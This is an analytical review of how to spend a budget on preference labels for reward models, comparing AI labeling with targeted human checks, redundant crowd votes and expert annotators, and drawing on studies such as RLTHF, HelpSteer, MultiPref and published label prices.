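A comparison with a low gap has a high training loss, so this is close to the rule that Chen and colleagues used to find suspicious items. They gained little from it because even perfect labels would have added little, while the AI labels here had much more room for improvement.

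The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. They ran it on a random quarter of each dataset, and in every round people labeled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole. On the conversations, six rounds raised accuracy on test comparisons from 74.7% to 89.6%, using about 9,700 human labels in a dataset of 161,000 comparisons. On the summaries, seven rounds raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%, using about 6,500 labels in a dataset of 93,000.

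Language models were also trained directly on the finished labels, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before this training.

| Source of training labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human checks | 52.5% | 59.8% |
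| GPT-4o, with targeted human checks | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Recorded human labels for everything | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Recorded human labels, after a reward model's corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted checks beat random checks on the same number of comparisons, by 5.6 points on the conversations and 2.5 on the summaries. Most random checks confirm labels that were already right. With the same number of human labels, running the method on half or a quarter of the data gave better reward models than running it on all the data, though an eighth seemed to be too little.

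### Who the human was

The "human" answers in these experiments came from labels already in the two datasets, not from new checks by people. Before using those labels, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of them and flipped each label where the model scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25% of the labels for the conversations and 20% for the summaries.

After the flips, every reference label matches that reward model's ranking. The checker in the experiment is therefore a reward model trained on human labels. It makes no errors against the reference labels, and its labels never vary. Another reward model can probably learn from it more easily than from people, who disagree with one another, so the accuracies near 90% may not carry over to a team with human annotators.

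Judging by the last two rows of the table, the corrections improved the labels. They raised the win rate by 4.7 points on the conversations and 0.8 on the summaries, without any new labels. A team that already has a large singly labeled dataset could try this before paying for more annotation. Correcting labels this way is risky where most raters share a mistake, because the reward model learns the mistake and flips the few labels that were right.

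Because all the human-check plans drew on the same reference labels, the design tests which comparisons to check but not how the checker's skill affects the outcome. If people need to check only 6% or 7% of the comparisons, a team could pay a reviewer 14 to 17 times the price of an ordinary label and spend no more than it would to label everything once, not counting the AI labels and the extra training. Whether a specialist at that price would do better than an ordinary rater on the same doubtful cases is untested.

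How the labels enter the training set matters as much as their source. In a separate test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues switched off parts of the method. After five rounds on the conversations, accuracy was 75.7% without any human labels and 75.8% with human labels that were neither repeated nor protected from doubtful AI labels. The full method reached 87.7%. On the summaries, the figures were 75.2%, 76.0% and 83.7%. Human labels that cover a fifth of the working data apparently have too little influence to offset the AI's mistakes unless they get extra weight.

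Using a weaker AI labeler made little difference once humans had checked 10% of the data. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on the conversations and 5.6 points behind on the summaries. After the checks, it was 0.4 points behind on the conversations and slightly ahead on the summaries.

But the method can miss consistent mistakes, because it looks for labels that break a pattern. If the AI consistently prefers the wrong answer to some type of question, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and those comparisons then have large positive gaps and count as reliable. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. For the conversation data, that is at most about 160 comparisons, which might reveal a broad misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a mistake on one kind of question.

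### Experts who check ordinary raters

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used people for both labeling and review to build a dataset of more than 120,000 comparisons for models that answer questions about images and video. Over 50 annotators worked for two months, while eight researchers in the field periodically checked samples and discussed them with the annotators. Low-quality samples were relabeled.

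Annotators scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked all the responses to a question, and gave reasons. This took more than eight minutes per question for one group of questions with long answers. When the responses take a long time to read, ranking is another way to get more comparisons from each prompt without collecting repeat votes, since four ranked responses contain six pairs. The dataset has about 30,000 questions, with about four comparisons per question.

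Ties normally produce no usable label. When all the responses were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct answer to serve as the winner, and when all were equally good, they inserted errors into one to make it the loser. This makes tied items usable, but it requires annotators to write as well as label, which presumably raises the price.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on this data did better than several with about 72 billion. It is hard to say how much the expert checks contributed, because Zhang and colleagues describe them but don't report how many samples annotators relabeled. Comparing reward models trained before and after the relabeling would have shown whether the checks were worth their cost. The dataset also differs from its predecessors in its questions, responses and the amount of detail in its labels, and any of these could explain the good results.

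The annotators' written explanations were accurate but brief, and training the reward model to reproduce them gave no significant improvement. The researchers instead used GPT-4o to expand the explanations into fuller critiques and trained the model on those. A team that plans to pay experts for explanations as well as labels may need a similar step.

### Ordinary labels against better ones

None of these four studies trains one reward model on several ordinary labels per comparison and another on a single expert label per comparison at the same total cost. The closest is a test in which Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators different amounts of help. It measures the value of more careful labels, but the costs aren't matched.

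| Labels added to the starting set | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Annotators also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Annotators followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Each kind of labeling covered a different set of comparisons. The researchers had checked beforehand that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. Chance differences between the sets could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels, but not the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol.

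The protocol let ordinary annotators do some of the work a team might otherwise hire specialists for. They had to look up factual claims, and they used a language model to run code and check the result. Liu and colleagues found language models with tools more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming, where the annotators were not always experts. For comparisons that only a domain expert could judge, they considered such models the only practical alternative to paying experts.

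They also measured how often labels made without language models matched the carefully checked ones, and found 81% agreement on objective comparisons and 76% on subjective ones. If the checked labels count as clean, then under the approximation an unaided label is worth 0.38 of a clean one on objective comparisons and 0.27 on subjective ones. If pairs are free, it is therefore worth paying up to 2.6 times the price of an unaided label for a fully checked one on objective comparisons, and up to 3.7 times on subjective ones. The majority of three unaided votes on an objective comparison would be about 91% accurate if their mistakes were independent, so the three votes together would be worth 0.66 of a clean label, at three times the price of a single unaided label.

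These upper limits are generous for subjective comparisons, where the checked label may be just one more opinion. The team would also need to know how much longer a checked label takes. Liu and colleagues report that a label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, but do not separate unaided labels from those made under the full protocol.

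## Agreement and expertise in collected preference datasets

Developers' datasets show how they have split their money between extra votes and better raters. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that OpenAI had labelers rank several responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, which gave one comparison for every pair of responses. Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2, and most later models used direct comparisons of two responses. Meta disclosed using more than a million comparisons. The chip company NVIDIA has since published datasets with 1% to 4% as many comparisons and several votes on each.

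### Several votes and a filter

NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked for at least three, because early tests suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra pair.

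The team then discarded about half of the ratings it had collected, so it collected roughly six for each response that has three in the finished dataset. It kept the three ratings closest to one another, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest, and dropped prompts whose ratings still differed by more than two points. Every rating also went through at least two human reviews.

To measure agreement, the researchers used weighted kappa, which is

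κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores) / (the same average if the scores were assigned to items at random).

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For helpfulness, kappa began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and removed outlying ratings, and reached 0.791 after the last filter. These steps overlapped, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better rating and how much from discarding ratings that disagreed.

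The effect of discarding is easier to see in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators also compared the two responses directly. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar votes and dropped the 10% of comparisons where even those three were more than two points apart. Of the remaining comparisons, 22% averaged zero, and dropping those raised kappa to 0.878. About 30% of the labeled comparisons were therefore not used for training, and the team paid for more than four votes for each comparison it used.

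Much of this increase would occur even if raters answered at random. Among five votes, at least three must favor the same response, and votes for the same response are never more than two points apart, so a comparison with five valid votes always passes the filter. Only comparisons with three or four votes can fail it.

If the five votes are −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, the three most similar are 2, 3 and 3, which average to 3 after rounding. The final rating is that the second response is much better, although two of the five people thought it was much worse.

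### Specialists in place of ordinary raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the three to five votes per comparison and added specialists. The dataset has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Science and mathematics prompts went to people with a relevant degree, programming prompts to people who had worked as software engineers, and prompts in 13 other languages to fluent speakers. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models. NVIDIA had avoided this expense for HelpSteer2 by removing programming and non-English prompts, which its annotators weren't qualified to judge.

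The specialists replaced ordinary raters on these prompts and did not check their work, so no comparison has labels from both groups. After filtering, kappa was nearly the same for general prompts (0.896), science (0.894) and code (0.897), but agreement is only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

Reward models trained on one part of the data at a time give a rough idea of what the specialists contributed. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of comparisons with known answers.

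| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 18,638 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| Science prompts, raters with degrees | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Code prompts, software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 54.8 |

With about a quarter as many comparisons, the science data did slightly better than the general data on RM-Bench but slightly worse on JudgeBench overall (68.9 against 69.7). The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their raters.

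The software engineers' labels produced the weakest coding judge on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their guidelines told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks count only whether the code works. Expert labels are therefore more useful the more closely the instructions match what the team wants. These instructions may suit a team building a programming assistant better than the benchmark scores indicate.

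### Two experts and two ordinary raters

MultiPref is unusual because experts and crowdworkers judged the same comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes it as 10,461 comparisons with four votes each, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The 227 annotators could also declare a tie, and about 26% of individual votes were ties after very long responses were removed. Collecting only one label per comparison would waste those votes. NVIDIA's annotators could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers.

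This design could answer a question that votes from a single pool leave open. The two pools in the earlier example looked the same from their votes alone, although one was 80% accurate on every item and the other shared a mistake on 15% of items. Experts who are right 90% of the time on every item would tell them apart:

| Agreement between | First pool | Second pool, with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
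| Two experts | 82% | 82% |
| An expert and an ordinary rater | 74% | 67% |
| Two ordinary raters | 68% | 68% |

If ordinary raters are only less careful than experts, their agreement with experts is higher than their agreement with one another, but lower than agreement among experts. If ordinary raters share a mistake, their agreement with experts falls to about the level of their agreement with one another, or below. Experts who share a taste would produce this second pattern too, so a team would have to run the test on prompts with factual answers.

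The published analyses that use MultiPref can't show whether the experts were worth a higher price, because they pool expert and crowdworker votes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained their reward models on one of the four votes, drawn at random from experts and crowdworkers, and tested them against a majority of all four. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much annotators disagree, but it also pools the votes.

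### Three reasons to disagree

Whether another opinion helps depends on why the first two annotators disagreed. Carelessness, missing knowledge and differences in taste each call for spending the budget differently.

Wang and colleagues asked several language models "How many r in strawberry?", and most answered two. A rater who prefers that answer to a correct one has probably clicked too quickly, since anyone who counts the letters will find three. More votes fix this kind of mistake, and an expert would cost more without being any more accurate.

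One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, which is a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. A rater who has never studied number theory will see a fluent explanation that names a famous algorithm. More votes from similar raters would add guesses, or repeat the same error if most of them trust the famous name. A single rater who knows number theory can recognize that the algorithm is wrong for the task.

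A third prompt, from MultiPref, is a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses are competent nonsense verse about beans. There is no correct choice between them, so neither more votes nor expert review would make the label more accurate. More votes would still help a team estimate what share of people prefer each poem.

Better instructions would resolve some disagreements between annotators. When a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response describes itself as a robust database server and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Adding a sentence about role-play to the guidelines would settle how to judge this prompt and similar ones, and would cost less than reviewing each one.

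### How much of it is taste

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting disagreements where no one had more than a slight preference. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the comparisons that NVIDIA had removed for disagreement. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons.

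The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. One disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
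| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Refusals made up most of the rest. They accounted for a much larger share of disagreements in MultiPref, where 20% involved two different ways of refusing. The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences more than annotators' errors.

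If this is right, expert knowledge could settle only a minority of the split votes. But the analysis depends on the researchers' reading of why people disagreed. When three of them classified the same 100 new examples, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The analysis also covers only comparisons where votes split, so it can't detect a mistake that all the annotators made.

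Many preferences also seem less stable than the word "taste" suggests. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's conversation data in two formats, once by picking the better of two responses and once by rating each response separately. The same two people judged each item in both formats.

Two students picking directly made the same choice 59% of the time, counting "no preference" as a choice. A single student's pick matched the ranking implied by their own ratings 60% of the time. A firm preference should stay the same when the format changes, so some of the disagreement between people is probably inconsistency within each person. The experiment didn't have students repeat the same format, and without that we can't tell how much of the inconsistency came from the change of format.

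The two formats also produced disagreement on mostly different items. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' ratings were three or more points apart, which happened on about 10% of items in one format and 13% in the other. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 means identical. Under adjudication, the wording of the question would therefore strongly affect which items reach the senior reviewer.

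Dropping the ambiguous items raised kappa for direct comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72. Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried to resolve these items by adding the votes from the other format, which gave each item four votes. Agreement on them rose from strongly negative to about zero, so the extra votes still did not produce a clear label. They judged the effect to be similar to discarding the items, which costs less.

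### Keeping the spread of votes

A team that has paid for several votes doesn't have to reduce them to one winner. It can train the reward model on a soft target, which is a probability instead of a yes or no. If a share p of the votes favored response A, and g is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is

loss = −p × log sigmoid(g) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(g)).

As with a mix of correct and incorrect labels, the gap g settles where sigmoid(g) = p, the share of labels favoring one response. The gap is 1.1 for a three-to-one vote and zero for an even split. If the three-to-one vote is reduced to a majority label, p becomes 1, so training keeps widening the gap as it would after a unanimous vote.

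Kaufmann and colleagues calculated the target from the strength of each vote as well as its direction. A clear preference counted as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. They subtracted the total for the rejected response from the total for the chosen one and divided by four to get the agreement. The target was 0.5 plus half the agreement, so it was 0.75 both for three clear votes against one and for four slight votes on the same side.

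Averaged over 30 training runs, soft targets improved accuracy over ordinary labels by only 0.2 points on MultiPref and 0.5 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Neither gain was statistically significant. One likely reason the gains were so small is that four votes measure the true split poorly. When people are evenly divided between two responses, four raters will all agree one time in eight.

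The researchers got better results using only the order of the agreement scores. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts small groups of comparisons by agreement. It then trains the reward model to give the comparisons at the top of each group larger reward gaps than those below, while still ranking the chosen response above the rejected one. With a group of one, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. ResponseRank raised the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 55.6.

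Cheaper measures of preference strength were not adequate substitutes for the extra votes. Ranking by whether each rater called the preference "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which was not significant. Ranking by how long a rater took lowered the score to 47.2, about the same as a random order.

None of these methods can be used if a senior reviewer overwrites the votes. Suppose three raters prefer a detailed answer, one prefers a short answer, and the reviewer picks the short one. The record then shows only a win for the short answer. If the detailed answer contained a factual error, the change is an improvement. If it was only longer than the reviewer likes, the team has replaced evidence of four people's preferences with one person's opinion. The team could keep the votes and store the reviewer's decision, with the reason for it, in a separate field.

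Storing every annotator's vote costs little, but a reward model won't necessarily learn from the votes. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate example. On test comparisons where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the chosen response was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all votes, so majority labels made the model more confident, as the formulas predict. But with either kind of training, the model was almost as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The researchers improved the AUC for detecting divisive comparisons by 0.16 by predicting a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number.

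### One house standard or several

Many teams would see this spread as a problem to solve. An assistant has to respond somehow when a user asks how to physically discipline a pet, and users may reasonably expect it to respond the same way tomorrow. Senior reviewers are well placed to enforce a house standard, meaning a written rule for such cases. The standard also makes ordinary labels more useful, since raters who know the rule no longer have to guess what "better" means. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may partly explain their annotators' moderate agreement.

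The objection is that the standard can hide legitimate minority preferences. If 70% of users like long answers and 30% like short ones, a majority of nine raters will prefer the long answer 90% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels learns that nearly everyone likes long answers. Labels from a single reviewer who likes long answers would leave out the minority preference completely. Quality control can also hide minority preferences, because a rule that removes annotators who often disagree with the others, like the one used for HelpSteer2, can remove people with unusual taste along with careless ones.

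Both arguments are sound, but for different prompts. On safety and refusals, the developer has to choose a policy, and training on inconsistent labels makes the model apply it inconsistently. Disagreements about length, format and poetry, the most common in both datasets, usually don't need a single answer. Without a written standard, a reviewer who settles them is applying personal preference.

### No equal-budget alternative

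Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter reward model on several datasets. It scored 88.8 on the RewardBench benchmark when trained on HelpSteer2, which was redundantly labeled, and 66.1 when trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. These results don't isolate the effect of redundancy, because HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, responses from stronger models, and better-trained annotators under closer supervision. NVIDIA didn't spend the same money on a larger, singly labeled version of HelpSteer2, so no one knows how that would have scored.

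ResponseRank has a similar gap. With agreement scores, it matched the ordinary method using about 30% fewer comparisons, which Kaufmann and colleagues present as a gain in data efficiency. But the agreement scores need four votes per comparison, while the ordinary method used one. Let ρ again be the cost of preparing a comparison, measured in labels. The new method is cheaper only if

0.7 × (ρ + 4) < ρ + 1,

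which requires ρ to be above 6. If comparisons are cheaper than that to prepare, the team would reach the same score for less money by labeling more of them once.

Researchers could use MultiPref to simulate the kind of test that Dligach and colleagues ran on verb senses. They could train one reward model on a single ordinary vote for every comparison, another on all four votes for a quarter of the comparisons, and a third on single expert votes for as many comparisons as the same budget would cover at expert rates.

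## What each kind of label costs

That test requires a figure for what an expert label costs. Published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some are wages, which exclude platform or vendor fees. Some are the prices clients pay, and others are research teams' own estimates, which may leave out unpaid work.

### Ordinary raters

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of a human preference label at $0.67 by multiplying the average length of a comparison between two summaries, 304 words, by Google's list price for classifying text, about $0.11 per 50 words. The list price ranged from $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, so the same method gives $0.55 to $0.78. The paper notes that its estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and any extra charge for experts. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) uses the $0.67 figure but describes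 it as what an earlier team paid Google Cloud's annotation service.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour and spending $1,000 in total on 2,000 choices between two responses and 4,000 ratings of single responses. That averages $0.17 per judgment, or about 33 seconds of work at that wage if the total included no fees. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3 for a comparison labeled by three annotators. At roughly 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is $0.88 per comparison, or $0.29 per vote.

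Liu and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per labeled comparison. This probably understates the full cost, because several authors labeled comparisons without pay to speed up the project. The estimate is also rough. If the cheapest labels took ten seconds and the most expensive took five minutes, the implied pay is $36 an hour for the cheapest and $8.40 for the most expensive.

Two studies from 2026 hired people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific at £9 ($12) an hour. Donhauser and colleagues paid £828 for two sets of 1,000 restaurant sentences, with three people labeling each sentence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reports a cost of $416 for labeling 5,000 TikTok comments. Neither price is a good guide to the cost of comparing summaries, because a short sentence takes only seconds to judge. An average summary comparison has 304 words, so reading alone takes 76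 seconds at 240 words a minute. At $12 an hour, that costs $0.25 before fees.

### Experts

Prices for expert labels are harder to find. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) recruited specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects through the labeling company Surge AI, "offering compensation at $250 per hour". If the specialists received all of that, the researchers presumably paid more, since Surge AI would also charge for its own work. At $250 an hour, a five-minute judgment costs $20.83, and three cost $62.50.

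Claru, which sells expert annotation, lists prices of $0.02 to $0.09 for a crowdsourced label, $50 to $100 for an outsourced expert label, and $80 to $120 for an in-house expert label in *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models*. That page gives only "custom pricing" for Claru's own service, but *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains*, also from Claru, gives $100 per label, or $60,000 for a batch of 600. Neither page has a separate price for checking a label or settling a disagreement, so a team planning review has to estimate it from the reviewer's hourly rate and the time a check takes.

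| Source | Year | What the money bought | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peering Through Preferences* | 2023 | One choice or rating by a crowdworker | $0.17 on average | Team's spending |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 2023 | One comparison of two summaries | $0.67 | Estimate from a client price list |
| *HRLAIF* | 2024 | One comparison, three annotators | ¥6.3 (about $0.88) | Team's stated cost |
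| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | One comparison, checked carefully | $0.10 to $0.70 | Team's estimate, some labor unpaid |
| Donhauser and colleagues | 2026 | One restaurant sentence, three crowdworkers | £0.41 (about $0.55) | Team's spending, platform fees included |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 2026 | One labeled TikTok comment | $0.083 | Team's spending |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | 2025 | One hour of a subject expert | $250 | Described as compensation |
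| Claru | Undated | One expert label | $100 | Vendor's price to clients |

AI labels are cheaper than nearly all of these. In the TikTok study, labeling about 26,000 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28, or about $0.001 each. Donhauser and colleagues estimate at most $0.0025 per sentence for a model run on their own hardware, but $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is not far below the price of three crowdworkers.

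### Preparing the pair

The best voting plan also depends on the cost of preparing a pair. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each response that GPT-4o wrote in early 2025, so two responses to an existing prompt cost about half a cent. They cite an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a response written by a person.

If a person charges about the same to write a prompt and an ordinary label costs $0.67, preparing each pair costs as much as 0.7 to 1.5 labels. With raters who are 70% accurate, three votes per pair are a better purchase than single labeling when preparation costs at least about one label. A team that already has its prompts is far below that point, while a team that pays people to write them could be on either side.

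### Work that the team pays for and discards

Labels also cost more when some are unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant several people, an unspecified person or one particular person. He hired 41 crowdworkers who listed English language as a skill and seven local students who had done well in linguistics. Each person labeled 48 comments in about an hour. The crowdworkers' labels cost $40.98 per 100, and the students' cost $68.75 per 100.

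Hartmann then kept only the people whose work looked good enough for a research assistant. This removed 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, but he still had to pay them, so the cost of 100 usable crowd labels rose to $93.33. At that price, the students were cheaper.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the filter would discard about half of any group, however careful its members were. It first removed people who failed an attention check by doing worse than chance on a few comments that could only be understood by opening the discussion thread. It then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Twenty of the 48 people remained, so about eight must have failed the attention check, and the others were removed for being in the lower half. If all eight who failed were crowdworkers and Hartmann had removed only them, 100 usable crowd labels would have cost about $51.

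The students' price also leaves out the filter, although only two of the seven passed it.

| Cost of 100 labels | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| All labels, counting only correct ones | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Labels from people who passed the filter | $93.33 | $240.63 |

Crowdworkers were right 68.5% of the time before the filter, and the 20 people who passed it, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%. If a label of accuracy q is worth roughly (2q − 1)² clean labels, a dollar bought 0.33 of a clean label before the filter and 0.35 after it. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes two categories and the task had three, but the extra accuracy seems to have barely covered the cost of the discarded work. A team would probably do worse, because Hartmann ranked people using reference answers for every comment, and most teams have such answers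 for only a few test items.

Experts' work gets discarded too. For the knowledge and mathematics questions in Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues paired a response that reached the right answer with one that didn't. Experts then checked the reasoning in the correct response, and the researchers dropped the 40% of pairs where it was unsound. If one expert spent five minutes on each pair at $250 an hour, the review would cost $20.83 per pair checked, or $34.72 per pair kept. The researchers had already dropped 20% of the prompts because all ten generated responses were right or all were wrong, but software could identify those prompts before any expert was paid.

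Labels also differ in how long they take to collect. Donhauser and colleagues gave their student raters course credit, and collecting the labels took several weeks, while each crowdworker study finished within two days. Claru says its expert service needs one to two weeks to qualify annotators for a new subject, and that building an in-house team takes 6 to 12 months.

### Does expert work pay for itself?

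Claru argues that expert labels are affordable despite their price, because expert annotation "costs 50-100x more per label but requires 93-94% fewer labels" to train an equally good reward model. The 93-94% figure is based on RLTHF, Xu and colleagues' method in which AI labels everything and people check the doubtful cases.

The claim is inconsistent with its own figures. A team that needs 6% to 7% as many labels, at 50 to 100 times the price each, pays 3 to 7 times as much in total.

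Claru's list prices make the gap much larger than the claim suggests. An expert label at $50 costs 556 times as much as a crowd label at $0.09, and other pairs of prices on the same page give ratios in the thousands. For a project of 10,000 ordinary labels, crowd labels would cost $200 to $900. Claru would replace them with 600 to 700 expert labels, which cost $60,000 to $70,000 at its $100 rate.

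Xu and colleagues took every human label in their experiments from two existing datasets and didn't compare experts with crowdworkers. The paper mentions subject experts, but as the only people in a client company who may be allowed to see all of its data.

The 93% to 94% reduction came from having AI do most of the labeling. A team using ordinary raters could do the same and would then need 600 to 700 labels from them, costing $63 or less. The saving applies equally to expert and ordinary raters, so it can't make up for the difference in price.

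On the larger of the two datasets, which has 161,000 comparisons, Xu and colleagues used about 9,700 human labels. Buying that many labels from experts at $100 each would cost $970,000. Buying one ordinary label for every comparison at $0.67 each would cost about $108,000.

Claru's pages show other signs of being unreliable on this research. One expands RLTHF as "Reinforcement Learning from Transformative Human Feedback" (the T stands for "Targeted"), and the other attributes the paper to two different first authors. A footnote on the second page says its price figures come from "industry practice" and not from the paper. Both pages describe the MM-RLHF dataset as the work of more than 50 experts, but it was the work of over 50 annotators and eight researchers who checked samples.

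Claru also argues, without relying on RLTHF, that a reward model trained on bad labels can lead the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. It says that finding and fixing this takes $50,000 to $200,000 in computing and two to four weeks of a researcher's time on each occasion. In the 10,000-label example, experts cost about $59,000 to $70,000 more than the crowd. If a failure costs $200,000 in computing, the expected savings would cover that difference if expert labels made the failure at least 30 to 35 percentage points less likely. If a failure costs $50,000, the computing savings would not cover the difference even if expert labels were certain to prevent it. Claru offers no evidence on how often such failures happen with either kind of label.

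Claru's practical advice is more sensible than its arithmetic. It recommends crowdworkers for tone, formatting and general helpfulness, and experts only for judging whether code, mathematics or science is correct. Ordinary raters are most likely to share a mistake in those subjects.

### A budget of $30,000

Suppose a team has $30,000 and pays $0.50 to prepare each pair, $1 for an ordinary label with accuracy 0.7, and $8 for an expert label with accuracy 0.9. These prices are invented round numbers. The last column estimates how many clean labels each plan's labels are worth, using the same approximation as before, which assumes that mistakes are independent.

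| Plan | Cost per pair | Pairs | Label accuracy | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary label | $1.50 | 20,000 | 0.70 | 3,200 |
| Two ordinary labels, and a third if they disagree | $2.92 | 10,274 | 0.78 | 3,315 |
| Three ordinary labels | $3.50 | 8,571 | 0.78 | 2,765 |
| Two ordinary labels, and an expert if they disagree | $5.86 | 5,119 | 0.87 | 2,773 |
| One expert label | $8.50 | 3,529 | 0.90 | 2,259 |

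Single labeling is worth about 40% more than expert labels here. It is 4% behind buying a third vote only after a disagreement, but that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the approximation.

Expert labels would match single labeling at $5.50. At $8, the expert would have to be right nearly 98% of the time, instead of 90%, to match it. The result is just as sensitive to the ordinary raters' accuracy. The $8 expert would beat single labeling if those raters were right less than about 67% of the time instead of 70%, and few teams know their raters' accuracy to within three percentage points.

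Suppose the team holds back $3,000 for review. The other $27,000 buys one ordinary label for each of 18,000 pairs, and about 5,400 of those labels are wrong. The $3,000 pays an expert to relabel 375 of the 18,000 pairs, or about 2%.

If the team picks those pairs at random, about 112 have a wrong label. The expert, who is wrong 10% of the time, corrects about 101 of them but also changes about 26 correct labels to wrong ones. The net gain is 75 correct labels at $40 each, which raises the accuracy of the whole set from 70% to 70.4%. The same $3,000 would buy 2,000 more pairs with one label each. Measured in clean labels, the reviews add 180 and the new pairs would add 320. Reviewing existing pairs at random is worthwhile only if a review costs less than $4.50. That is a dollar below the limit for a new expert-labeled pair, because the review replaces a label that the team has already paid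 for.

Choosing the pairs well makes a large difference. In *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), AI models labeled a dataset about disasters, and people labeled the items where the models' labels were least certain. In each of three rounds, people labeled 5% of the dataset for about $2.70.

| Round | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human round | 79.30% | 82.20% | $2.69 |
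| Next round, by a vision-language model | 82.20% | 82.51% | $1.42 |
| Second human round | 83.57% | 86.28% | $2.69 |
| Third human round | 86.44% | 89.37% | $2.72 |

When people relabeled 5% of the items, accuracy rose by 2.7 to 2.9 points, so at least 54% to 59% of the labels they replaced must have been wrong. Before the first human round, only 21% of randomly chosen labels would have been wrong. Human relabeling cost about $0.93 per point of accuracy gained, compared with about $4.60 for the vision-language model in the following round.

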